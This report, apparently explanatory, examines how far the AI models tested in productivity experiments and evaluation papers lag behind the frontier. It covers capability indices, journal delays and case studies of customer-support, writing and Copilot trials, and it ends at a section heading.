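# The lag between the AI models tested in field studies and the current frontier

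## What does it mean for a study to lag behind the frontier?

An experiment on how much artificial intelligence (AI) changes what people get done at work can take months or years to design, run and publish. The leading AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, so readers often see results about a model that its maker has already replaced. A study's *model vintage* is the release date and generation of the model it tested. The *frontier model* is the most capable model publicly available at a given date. A study's *vintage lag* is the gap between the model it tested and the frontier model at the time the study is published or read.

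That last definition includes only publicly available models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable can therefore count as a frontier model, while Mythos and models that companies have built but not released cannot.

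### Experiments on people and tests of models

An AI productivity experiment measures how people's output changes when they can use an AI system. The standard design is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), in which researchers decide by chance who works with AI and who works without it. Some trials assign tasks instead of people, so that one worker does some jobs with AI and others without. Nobody can watch the same person do the same hour of work both ways. Chance assignment gets round the difficulty because it makes the two groups alike on average in skill, experience and motivation, and a difference in output larger than luck would produce must then come from the AI. The estimated effect is a difference between two averages:

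effect = (mean output with AI) − (mean output without AI)

Suppose that an insurer randomly assigns 200 of 400 claims handlers to use an AI assistant. The handlers with the assistant settle an average of 6 claims an hour and the others settle 5, so the estimated effect is one claim an hour, or 20%. If the standard deviation within each group is 2 claims an hour, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 claims an hour, or roughly 12% to 28%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many handlers, which is one reason these trials are slow and costly. The 20% is an estimate for these handlers, with this much training, using one version of one product in one year.

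A *field study* is any study of people doing real work with AI. Many are randomized controlled trials (RCTs), but economists also use looser designs, such as comparing offices that got a tool early with offices that got it late.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and it produces a score for a model without involving any workers. An *evaluation study* is similar. Researchers give a model fixed questions or cases, often in medicine or law, and grade the model's own answers. Anyone who has the questions can give them to a newer model later, whereas repeating a field experiment requires recruiting people again.

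An evaluation study is not a field study, even if its tasks are realistic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and one attempt, with no human help. The test measured how well the models did Epoch's work on their own, not how much faster or better Epoch's staff would work with the models' help, which is what a productivity experiment estimates.

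Most of the large audits of this lag cover evaluation studies, so their findings may not carry over to field studies. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited more than 18,000 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and the typical paper was an off-the-shelf test of a named model. It also cites a review by Chen and colleagues of 4,609 clinical papers on language models, which found only 19 prospective RCTs.

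### Calendar age and capability

A study can be behind in calendar time, in capability, or in the way its authors set the model up.

Lag is easiest to measure in calendar time. *Model age* is the time from a model's release to the publication of a study that tests it. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) computes it as the number of days from the release of the newest model a paper names to the paper's publication. This understates the lag of papers that ran most of their analysis on older models. Iacono also distinguishes calendar distance from generational distance, which is the number and scale of successor releases since the test, because two models of the same age may have had very different numbers of successors.

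Age is a poor guide to how much better the newer models are. For that one needs the *capability gap*, the difference in measured ability between the tested model and the frontier model at a stated date, and some scale on which to measure it. The scale here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built from 41 benchmarks (as of June 2026). A single benchmark serves badly for long comparisons, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch gets round this by using models that have taken several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability,

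expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and a the steepness of its curve. Epoch estimates all these quantities together, so that success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one.

The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's "time horizon", as estimated by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

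In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch fitted a straight line through the models that set a new high on release and found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, came out that month. The models without such reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by about 6 points a year.

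These scores show that a model's age doesn't determine how far its capability lags behind the frontier. Scores rose 4 points in the about 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 points in the less than 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A study published when its model was a little over a year old could therefore have been slightly out of date in mid-2024 but badly out of date in mid-2025.

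Epoch AI warns that the index can overrate some models because companies can tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Scores also change as new results come in. In addition, a single overall score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall (three points below its October score), 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. A trial with programmers would therefore have had to use Claude Fable 5.1 to be current, even though GPT-6 Astra led the overall index.

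The ECI measures performance on benchmarks, not output at work, so a gap of 20 ECI points cannot be converted into a known difference in productivity. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### The same generation in a different set-up

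Researchers can also test a weaker model from the current generation. Companies sell most generations in several tiers, with cheaper and faster versions below the best one. Gringras and Salahshoor call it *tier lag* when a stronger sibling of the tested model was already available at the time of the test and the two were released within 90 days of each other.

Testing a lower-tier model can leave a study as far behind the frontier as testing a year-old one. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day in February 2024, and Epoch AI scores them at 120 and 127. At the pace of that period, those 7 points amount to more than a year of progress at the frontier. The gap is wider among OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models. GPT-5.5 scores 159 and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast version released 12 days after them, scores 144. A trial that used Instant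 in May 2026 would have tested a new model with roughly the capability that the frontier had reached in early 2025.

The settings used in a study also affect what a model can do. Users can switch reasoning on or off in many models. They can also connect a model to tools such as web search, or run it inside *scaffolding*, the surrounding software that lets a model plan, act in steps and check its work. The losses from these choices can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a hypothetical test that falls short of the best set-up in nine respects. If the test keeps 95% of the model's capability in each, 63% (0.95⁹) is left overall, and at 90% each, only 39% is left. They add that the calculation treats the nine factors as independent, when in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

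Researchers running a field study may not know exactly which model they are testing, because workers use products rather than bare models. A product name such as "ChatGPT" can cover different models at different times. Iacono notes that when a request to Claude Fable 5 set off its safeguards, Anthropic could pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Participants in a trial of Fable 5 might then have done part of their work with Opus 4.8, which scores about 5 points lower, without the researchers knowing which part.

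### When the researchers tested, when they published, when someone reads

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose that one company always makes the frontier model, and that it releases Model 1 at the start of January 2025, Model 2 in September 2025, Model 3 in March 2026 and Model 4 in September 2026. Suppose also that the models score 142, 151, 158 and 165, which puts them on Epoch AI's fitted trend line, extended for Model 4. Economists run a trial with Model 1 in the spring of 2025 and post a working paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, that December. In November 2026, an official cites the paper in a report on AI and jobs.

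| Date | Event | Frontier model | Generations behind | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Trial runs with Model 1 | Model 1 (142) | 0 | 0 points |
| December 2025 | Working paper appears | Model 2 (151) | 1 | 9 points |
| November 2026 | Official cites the paper | Model 4 (165) | 3 | 23 points |

The economists' estimate is as sound in November 2026 as it was when they made it. The model age will stay at 11 months because both of its dates are in the past, but the capability gap grows for as long as people cite the paper. More than half of the final gap in this example opened after publication, so a faster journal could not have prevented that part.

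If the economists use a cheaper tier that scores 5 points below Model 1, the gaps become 5, 14 and 28 points. The extra 5 points come from the choice of product and would remain even if the paper had appeared on the last day of the trial.

Published measurements of the lag use different dates, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Gringras and Salahshoor compare the tested model with the frontier at the time of testing, and by that method the original trial, which used the full Model 1, has no gap. Iacono's method, which measures the lag up to publication, gives 11 months. The official in November 2026 can't learn from either figure how far the frontier has moved since the trial. Gringras and Salahshoor define their subject as the difference between the systems a paper reports on and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about, but their main measurement leaves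 out the time between the test and the reading.

### Outsiders and the charge of pessimism

*Outsiders* here are the economists, generalist forecasters, officials and journalists who judge AI progress from published evidence rather than from work inside AI laboratories. The claim to be tested is that vintage lag makes them too pessimistic about that progress, meaning that they underestimate what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, or how much it will add to economic output.

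The error usually comes from wording. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a composite case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, with no reasoning and no tools. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, and a doctor who reads either one reasonably concludes the same. Because both leave out the model's name and settings, an observation about one system at one time becomes a present-tense claim about all of them.

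A constant lag makes published evidence understate the level of AI capability but not its pace. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and every study trails it by exactly one year. The published evidence is then always 14 points too low, but it still rises by 14 points a year, and a reader who knows about the delay can correct for it by adding 14 points. The pace looks too slow only if the delay is growing. If it lengthened by three months every year, the apparent rate would fall to 14 × (1 − 0.25), or 10.5 points a year.

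The claim also depends on newer models producing larger effects. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the evaluations in their audit, and they caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". The results of field studies may stay valid longer than those of model tests. Iacono argues that statements about what AI can and cannot do go out of date quickly, while findings about trust, learning and workflow often last longer, although the model remains part of what the researchers tested.

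Even if effects grow with each generation of models, outsiders may already allow for that. A forecaster who reads a trial of a two-year-old model may raise the estimate by the right amount, or by too much. If most firms still use older or cheaper models, an old trial may describe current work quite accurately, even if it is a poor guide to what the frontier model could do. Some economists expect modest gains because they think firms reorganise slowly, and a trial of the newest model might not change their view.

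## How does a productivity experiment end up testing an old model?

The best-known productivity experiments began with AI tools that were new at the time, but the tools aged while the researchers worked. To publish a result in a journal, researchers have to raise money, get ethics approval, agree terms with an employer, choose a tool, recruit participants, collect and analyse data, post a working paper and pass peer review. The time this takes varies enormously. An experiment on professional writing went from its first participant to a journal in under six months, while a study of customer-support workers took more than four and a half years.

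### Before the first participant

Papers tend not to date the earliest stages, so readers have to infer how long they took. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT on writing tasks. They name three funders, the MIT committee that approved the research and the public registry where they filed their plan in advance, but they don't give dates for the funding, approval or filing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the experiment began on 27 January 2023, so any preparation specific to ChatGPT took at most 58 days. That is probably close to the minimum, because the product was already public, the participants came from an online platform, and no employer had to agree.

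Before a company adopts a new technology, it usually gathers information, puts the product through security and legal approval, and tries it on a small scale, according to Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). How long this takes varies widely between firms. Researchers also need a data agreement. Chen and Stratton's was with Jellyfish, a company that analyses the activity of software teams, which was entitled to check the manuscript for proprietary information before release.

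Some researchers avoid most of this by analysing trials that companies run for their own purposes. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) uses three such trials of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer had run them to decide whether, or how widely, to adopt it. The economists had no say over when the trials began and ended, and registered their study afterwards.

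At some point the researchers or the employer must also stop updating the tool. If the model changes halfway through a trial, the result is an average of two treatments. For example, if an assistant saves 10% of working time with the old model and 20% with its replacement, a trial that switches at the midpoint will show a saving of about 15%, which is wrong for both models. Keeping the same model throughout avoids this problem, but the model ages during the trial. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, controlled the tool strictly, assigning each participant one of 13 named models, or none, on a purpose-built website. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave programmers more freedom and let them use whichever tools they liked.

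### Recruitment and data collection

Recruiting online is quick, but many applicants are unsuitable. Merali wanted experienced consultants, data analysts and managers, and the screening survey removed about 90% of applicants. The final sample of just over 500 therefore implies roughly 5,000 applicants. An employer can supply hundreds or thousands of qualified people at once, but it also has to train them and keep its business running.

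Data collection itself can be short. Noy and Zhang collected their data in 25 days because each participant did only two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Trials inside companies take longer because researchers must wait for ordinary work to accumulate. The three Copilot trials each lasted two to eight months.

### Journal review

Economists have carefully measured only the journal stage. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022) collected dates for articles in four of the five most prestigious economics journals and in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The 308 articles from 2020 took an average of 26.4 months from submission to acceptance and 34.3 months from submission to publication. The median time to acceptance was 22 months, and a tenth of the articles took 50 months or more. Articles in three leading journals of political science and psychology averaged 14.4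 months to acceptance and 23.0 months to publication. Those in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* averaged 7.2 months to acceptance and 9.4 months to publication.

The acceptance date is better for measuring the delay to readers, since many journals now put the final text online within weeks of accepting it. One exception is the article by Hadavand and colleagues, which was already forthcoming in June 2022 and came out in the first issue of 2024.

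At its recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier advances about 31 points during a wait of 26.4 months, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5. It advances about 8 points during the 7.2-month wait at the two science journals.

Referees cause only part of the delay. For three of the journals, Hadavand and colleagues could separate the months a paper spent with editors and referees from the months its authors spent revising it. For papers that took a middling time to appear, review and revision each took about 10 months. For the slowest, revision took 26 months and review took 18. A typical article went through three rounds of submission. Those rounds may improve the analysis, but they don't change which model the participants used.

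These figures understate the wait for many papers because they exclude the time before submission to the journal that eventually accepts the paper. The top journals accept only about 6% of submissions, and a paper that three journals have rejected may have lost a year or more before that final submission.

### Seven studies and the models they missed

The table below gives dates for seven studies, three of which this report has not mentioned before. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer-support workers, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) studied a single programming task, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied consultants.

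The names in brackets are the frontier models at the time. Where several companies' models were close, choosing one was a judgement call. For 2026, the table shows only that models stronger than GPT-5 were available. A dash marks preprints and working papers.

| Study | Tool | Data collected | First public version (frontier then) | Journal publication (frontier then) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
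| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support assistant built on GPT-3 | From August 2020, mostly autumn 2020 to winter 2021 | 23 April 2023 (GPT-4) | Second quarterly issue of 2025 (o3) | 15% more chats resolved per hour |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | Between June 2021 and February 2023 | February 2023 (GPT-3.5) | – | One coding task done 55.8% faster |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 27 January to 21 February 2023 | 10 March 2023 (GPT-3.5) | 14 July 2023 (GPT-4) | Time down 40%, quality up 18% |
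| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2023 | 2023 (GPT-4) | 11 March 2026 (stronger than GPT-5) | Productivity up 12–25% on 18 tasks |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 versions | September 2022 to December 2023 | By October 2024 (o1-preview) | 2026 (stronger than GPT-5) | 26% more completed coding tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 (o3) | – | Tasks took 19% longer |
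| Chen and Stratton | Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code | January 2021 to March 2026 | 7 January 2026 (stronger than GPT-5) | – | Coding agents: 23% more code submissions, no clear rise in finished work |

The studies differ in design, so their effects can't be read as a series over time. Peng and colleagues, like Noy and Zhang, gave set tasks to people they had recruited, so neither study is strictly a field study. Chen and Stratton used records of real jobs, but they compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it late or not at all, and the adoption dates were not randomised. Becker and colleagues ran the only randomised field experiment in the table whose data come from 2025 or later.

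By the time each of these studies appeared in a journal, a stronger model than the one it tested was on sale. The model in Noy and Zhang's study was one generation behind. The model in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had been followed by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

### Five years with a customer-support assistant

The customer-support study took place at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat, and a typical chat lasts 40 minutes. The company bought an assistant from an AI supplier. The assistant followed each chat as it happened, suggested replies and pointed the worker to relevant internal documents. Workers could ignore its suggestions, and on average they used 38% of them.

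The supplier had built the assistant on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and trained it further on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to the best workers' chats. The model was still recent when the company ran a randomized pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020. If the results had come out that winter, there would have been little or no lag between the model tested and the frontier.

The wider rollout ran mainly from the autumn of 2020 to the winter of 2021, at a pace limited by training and licences. Each worker had to attend a three-hour online training session before getting access. Only two of the supplier's employees taught these sessions, and both had other full-time duties. The company had also capped the number of licences because the technology was expensive and largely untried. On average, 5% of a team's active members had the assistant in October 2020, and 70% had it by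 January 2021.

These bottlenecks slowed the rollout, but they also made the study possible. Because colleagues in the same office got access in different months, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare them with a *difference-in-differences* regression. In outline it is

chats resolved per hour = worker effect + month effect + β × (has the assistant) + γ × (experience) + error

The worker effect accounts for consistent differences in speed between workers, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects everyone at once, such as tax season. β is then how much a worker's output changed on gaining access, relative to colleagues who did not gain access that month. The method relies on the assumption that the two groups' output would otherwise have followed parallel paths.

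With adjustments only for month and location, access appears to raise output by 0.47 chats an hour, or 24%. But the workers who got the assistant were already better, resolving 2.0 chats an hour beforehand against 1.7 for those who never got it. Adding controls for individual workers and their experience lowers the estimate to 0.30 chats an hour on a base of 1.97, which is the commonly cited 15%. In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report effects of similar size for the 22 workers in the pilot who received the assistant. The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, while the most skilled resolved chats no faster and their quality fell slightly.

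Most of the rollout studied in "Generative AI at Work" was over by early 2021, but the first draft is dated 23 April 2023. Working through 3 million chats by 5,172 workers presumably took some of those roughly two years. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and, in March 2023, GPT-4. The paper's first readers were reading about a model two generations old, probably with ChatGPT in mind.

Drafts by Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not always make clear how old the tested model was. In one dated 7 November 2024, they described the assistant as built on "a recent version" of OpenAI's GPT family. In a draft dated 18 November, they identified the model as GPT-3, which dated from 2020 and was no longer recent.

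The article appeared in the second 2025 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, about two years after the first draft, which is an ordinary delay for a leading economics journal. By then, the frontier had reached about 147 points on Epoch AI's fitted trend, roughly 20 above GPT-4. The journal stage alone therefore put the study further behind the frontier by about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

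How dated the finding is depends on more than the age of GPT-3. Part of the assistant's value came from passing on the replies of the company's best workers to novices, and a newer model would draw on the same chats. The newer model might increase the gain or do the job without the worker.

### Seven months with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang's experiment had none of these bottlenecks. They recruited marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human-resources staff and managers through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant received $10, plus up to $14 for quality, to do two writing tasks suited to their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced professionals graded the work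 without knowing who had used AI.

The last participant finished on 21 February 2023, and the working paper is dated 10 March, 17 days later. GPT-3.5 was still the frontier model on that date, so the paper's results were for a current model, which is rare for a working paper. They were a model behind four days later, when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March.

Noy and Zhang published their experiment in *Science* on 14 July 2023, seven and a half months after ChatGPT's release. An economics journal with ordinary delays would have published it in late 2025. *Science* is a general science journal like *Nature*, where Hadavand and colleagues found short review times.

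Noy and Zhang gave up some realism for speed, as they acknowledge. Their tasks were short and self-contained and required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, which made ChatGPT unusually useful. Two weeks later they asked participants about their actual jobs. About a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was of no use to them there, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers and products. An experiment inside one of those companies could have measured that difficulty, but it would have taken much longer, and its results on GPT-3.5 would probably have appeared well after GPT-4 was released.

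### Three trials of GitHub Copilot

Research on Copilot shows the same trade-off between a study's speed and its realism. Peng and colleagues asked recruited programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. A single task like this is easy to run and time, but Becker and colleagues object that it is unlike most software development and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training.

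Cui and colleagues had data on the real work of thousands of programmers, but the data was noisy. They counted *pull requests*, which are finished pieces of code that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Before the trial, programmers in Microsoft's control group completed an average of 0.86 a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and many weeks had none. Differences of 10% or 20% are hard to detect against that much variation, so the trial needed a great many people or weeks.

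Low take-up made this worse. In September 2022 Microsoft emailed an invitation to about half of its 1,746 programmers in the trial. ChatGPT did not yet exist, few people had heard of AI coding tools, and only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. To recover the effect on people who actually used Copilot, Cui and colleagues used an instrumental-variable estimate, which in its simplest form is

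effect on users = (output of invited − output of uninvited) / (share of invited using it − share of uninvited using it)

About 0.5% of the uninvited group had access to Copilot for other reasons, so the denominator was 0.08. If Copilot raised users' output by 26%, the invited group as a whole would have produced only about 2% more than the uninvited group, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation.

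Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and take-up rose to 42.5%. The precision of such an estimate depends on the square of the difference in use, so each week at the higher rate provided as much information as about 28 weeks at the lower rate ((0.42/0.08)²). But there were few weeks at the higher rate, because Microsoft ended the trial early, in April 2023, after programmers in the control group heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too. Rapid progress had shortened the trial, since it is harder to keep a control group from using a tool as the tool becomes more impressive.

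The Accenture trial ran from July to December 2023 with only 320 programmers. At the manufacturer, all 3,054 programmers in the trial received Copilot within two months in autumn 2023, some teams six weeks before others. No single trial produced a precise estimate, so Cui and colleagues pooled them. The combined estimate is a 26% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

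Pooling the data made the estimates more precise but made it less clear which model version they describe. The data span 16 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and Copilot itself was changing. Cui and colleagues were presenting results by October 2024, and *Management Science* later accepted *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The product they tested completed lines and short passages of code as people typed. By 2026 many firms were using coding agents, which plan and carry out longer programming jobs with little supervision. Chen and Stratton analyse these agents separately from the older assistants.

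### Where the months go

Dates from the three best-documented cases show how unevenly the stages contribute.

| Stage | Customer support | Professional writing | Copilot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the experiment or rollout | About 7 months | 25 days | 16 months |
| From then to the first public version | About 2 years | 17 days | 10 months at most |
| First public version to journal | About 2 years | 4 months | At least 14 months |

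Journal review was the longest stage of the writing experiment, taking three quarters of the time between the first participant and publication. In the customer support study, review and the interval before the first draft tied as the longest stages. In the Copilot trials, data collection took about as long as any later stage. The table omits preparation because the dates are missing, but preparation could add many months in studies that need an employer to take part.

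The interval between data and draft ranges from 17 days to about two years, a wider spread than at any other stage, and no journal is involved. Noy and Zhang were quick because they had designed the data collection themselves and filed a plan beforehand. Researchers who use a company's existing records first have to work out what the records mean.

Releasing a working paper avoids the entire delay in the last row. Many economists release them because publishing is slow, according to an abstract by Lusher, Yang and Carrell that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Slow economists, crowding each other out* (2021). In the customer support study, this saved about two years. But a working paper doesn't shorten the delay before the draft, so anyone who read that one the day it came out was still more than two years behind the experiment.

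The main result of Noy and Zhang's study hardly changed between the March working paper and the July version. The reported cut in time taken with ChatGPT went from 37% to 40%, and the rise in grades was 0.45 standard deviations in both. A secondary finding changed a great deal. The share of the ChatGPT group who said they had submitted its first answer unedited was 68% in March and 33% in July. Waiting for the later version therefore mattered little for estimating the time saving, but it did matter for judging whether people check the AI's work.

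Working papers also carry less weight than journal articles. Hadavand and colleagues point out that journalists often ask whether a study has passed peer review, and that the sheer number of unreviewed papers makes the good ones hard to find. An official who accepts only journal articles will read about older models than one who reads working papers.

Authors can also add newer data to a draft, though few do. Chen and Stratton posted their first version in January 2026, and their August 2026 version includes data up to March. They could extend the study because their data arrive continuously from firms' own systems, whereas a finished trial produces no new data. The tradeoff is that their study lacks random assignment.

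Researchers keep citing old experiments long after publication. In their August 2026 draft, Chen and Stratton cite Noy and Zhang, Peng and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that AI can raise productivity on specific tasks. The customer-support pilot studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues was six years old by then, but the citations are reasonable because the claim is only that such gains are possible.

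## How far behind are published studies, and is peer review to blame?

By the time researchers publish a test of an AI model, the model is typically nine to eighteen months old. Peer review accounts for about a third of that age, and the rest builds up before submission. These figures come from audits of evaluation studies, most of them medical, and apply only partly to productivity experiments.

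### The gap on the day of the test

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit is the largest of these and the only one to measure the gap in capability as well as in time. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, and got 112,303 results. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named model and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they calculated how many ECI points its best model was behind the frontier on the test date.

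Epoch AI had scored the models tested in 12,668 of the papers. The median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, and the middle half were between 1 and 17 points behind. About one in six had tested the frontier model itself.

A gap of 10.45 points is nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year (10.45 / 14 × 12), or ten months at the average pace of about 12.5 points a year over the audit's main period, March 2023 to April 2026. The conversion is less reliable for the oldest papers. The same gap would be 21 months at 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the pace at 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, which gives 16 months for older papers and 8 for newer ones. Nearly two thirds of the papers appeared in 2025 or later, so nine or ten months is a fair conversion of the overall gap.

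The headline figure is less certain, because most papers don't say when the authors ran the test. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract the full text of 4,757 papers, and only 18% gave a date. For the others, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three months of progress.

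The table shows how the results change with the assumed delay between test and publication.

| Assumed delay | Median gap (ECI points) | In months, at 14 points a year | Growth of the gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 12.7 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 10.8 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (headline) | 10.45 | 9.0 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 6.6 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3.3 | 1.83 |
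| Stated dates only | 3.52 | 3.0 | – |

If the true delay between testing and publication is longer than the assumed 180 days, the calculation compares the model with a frontier that did not exist when the test took place. Suppose researchers tested GPT-4o in July 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the frontier model, and published in mid-September 2025. The true gap is about 1 point. The 180-day rule dates the test to March 2025, when o1 was the frontier model, and the gap becomes 14 points.

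Errors of this kind are probably common among journal articles. Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because it approximates the usual time from submission to publication, so it allows no time for analysis, writing or an earlier rejection. Their figure of 10.45 points is therefore closer to the gap on the day of submission. The true gap at testing is probably smaller, but the 746 papers with stated dates can't be used to determine how much smaller because they are not a random sample. Among medical papers, 28% gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers.

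For preprints, the 180-day rule can instead make the gap too small, because it dates the test too early when researchers post a paper only a few weeks after testing. The audit's median gap is 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv preprints, and applying one rule to both may have exaggerated that difference.

### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

A missing version number can also inflate the measured lag. In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the main model appears only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor scored all of them as the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023. If a 2025 paper actually used GPT-4o, this makes its model look about 16 points weaker than it was. They counted 185 papers from 2026 as tests of GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 33 of those papers name such a model.

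Other ways of handling these papers lower the median gap. Dropping every paper that mentions an unversioned ChatGPT lowers it to 7.49 points. Assuming that the authors used the best model then available in ChatGPT, including paid versions, lowers it to 2.21. A middle assumption, that they used the publicly known default at the time, lowers it to 9.01.

The full text of 189 papers showed which version the researchers had used. The GPT-3.5 assumption overstated the gap in 119 of them and was right in the other 70. The middle course is also sometimes wrong, since 46 of the 75 tests run after GPT-4o came out used an older model. Many researchers were testing old models, though not always as old as the headline calculation assumes.

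Some of the audit's choices shrink the gap instead. When a paper tested several models, the audit counted only the most capable one, and using the weakest scored model raises the median to 14.01 points. The median stayed above zero under every rule that Gringras and Salahshoor tried. Published tests clearly trail the frontier, but the gap at the time of testing could be anywhere from about three to ten months.

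### A growing gap and general conclusions

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year on the headline assumptions, though not steadily. The median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. It probably dipped in 2024 because the frontier had been moving slowly. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so researchers who tested it stayed close to the frontier without having to hurry. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

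The gap could have widened even if researchers had not slowed down. A constant delay of nine months leaves a study 4.5 points behind when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, and 10.5 points behind when it rises by 14. The frontier's acceleration in late 2024 could account for much of the gap's growth by itself. The models in published tests improved by about 8.4 points a year (the frontier's 12.5 minus the gap's growth of 4.07), so someone who followed these papers would have seen roughly two thirds of the frontier's pace.

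An old model misleads readers less if the abstract names it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw their conclusion about AI or language models in general. They used a language model to classify the abstracts, and it flagged only about 42% as general. They raised the estimate after coding a sample by hand and finding that the model had missed about a quarter of the general conclusions but rarely mislabelled a specific one as general.

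The estimate depends somewhat on who does the coding, since one author's labels alone give 50.2% and the other's 58.6%. It also treats all general conclusions alike, whether a study tested a dozen frontier models or one free chatbot. The upward trend is clearer than the exact share. In the hand-coded sample, the share rose from 42% for 2022–24 to 60% for 2025–26, while the differences between models on sale were growing.

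### How old the model is at publication

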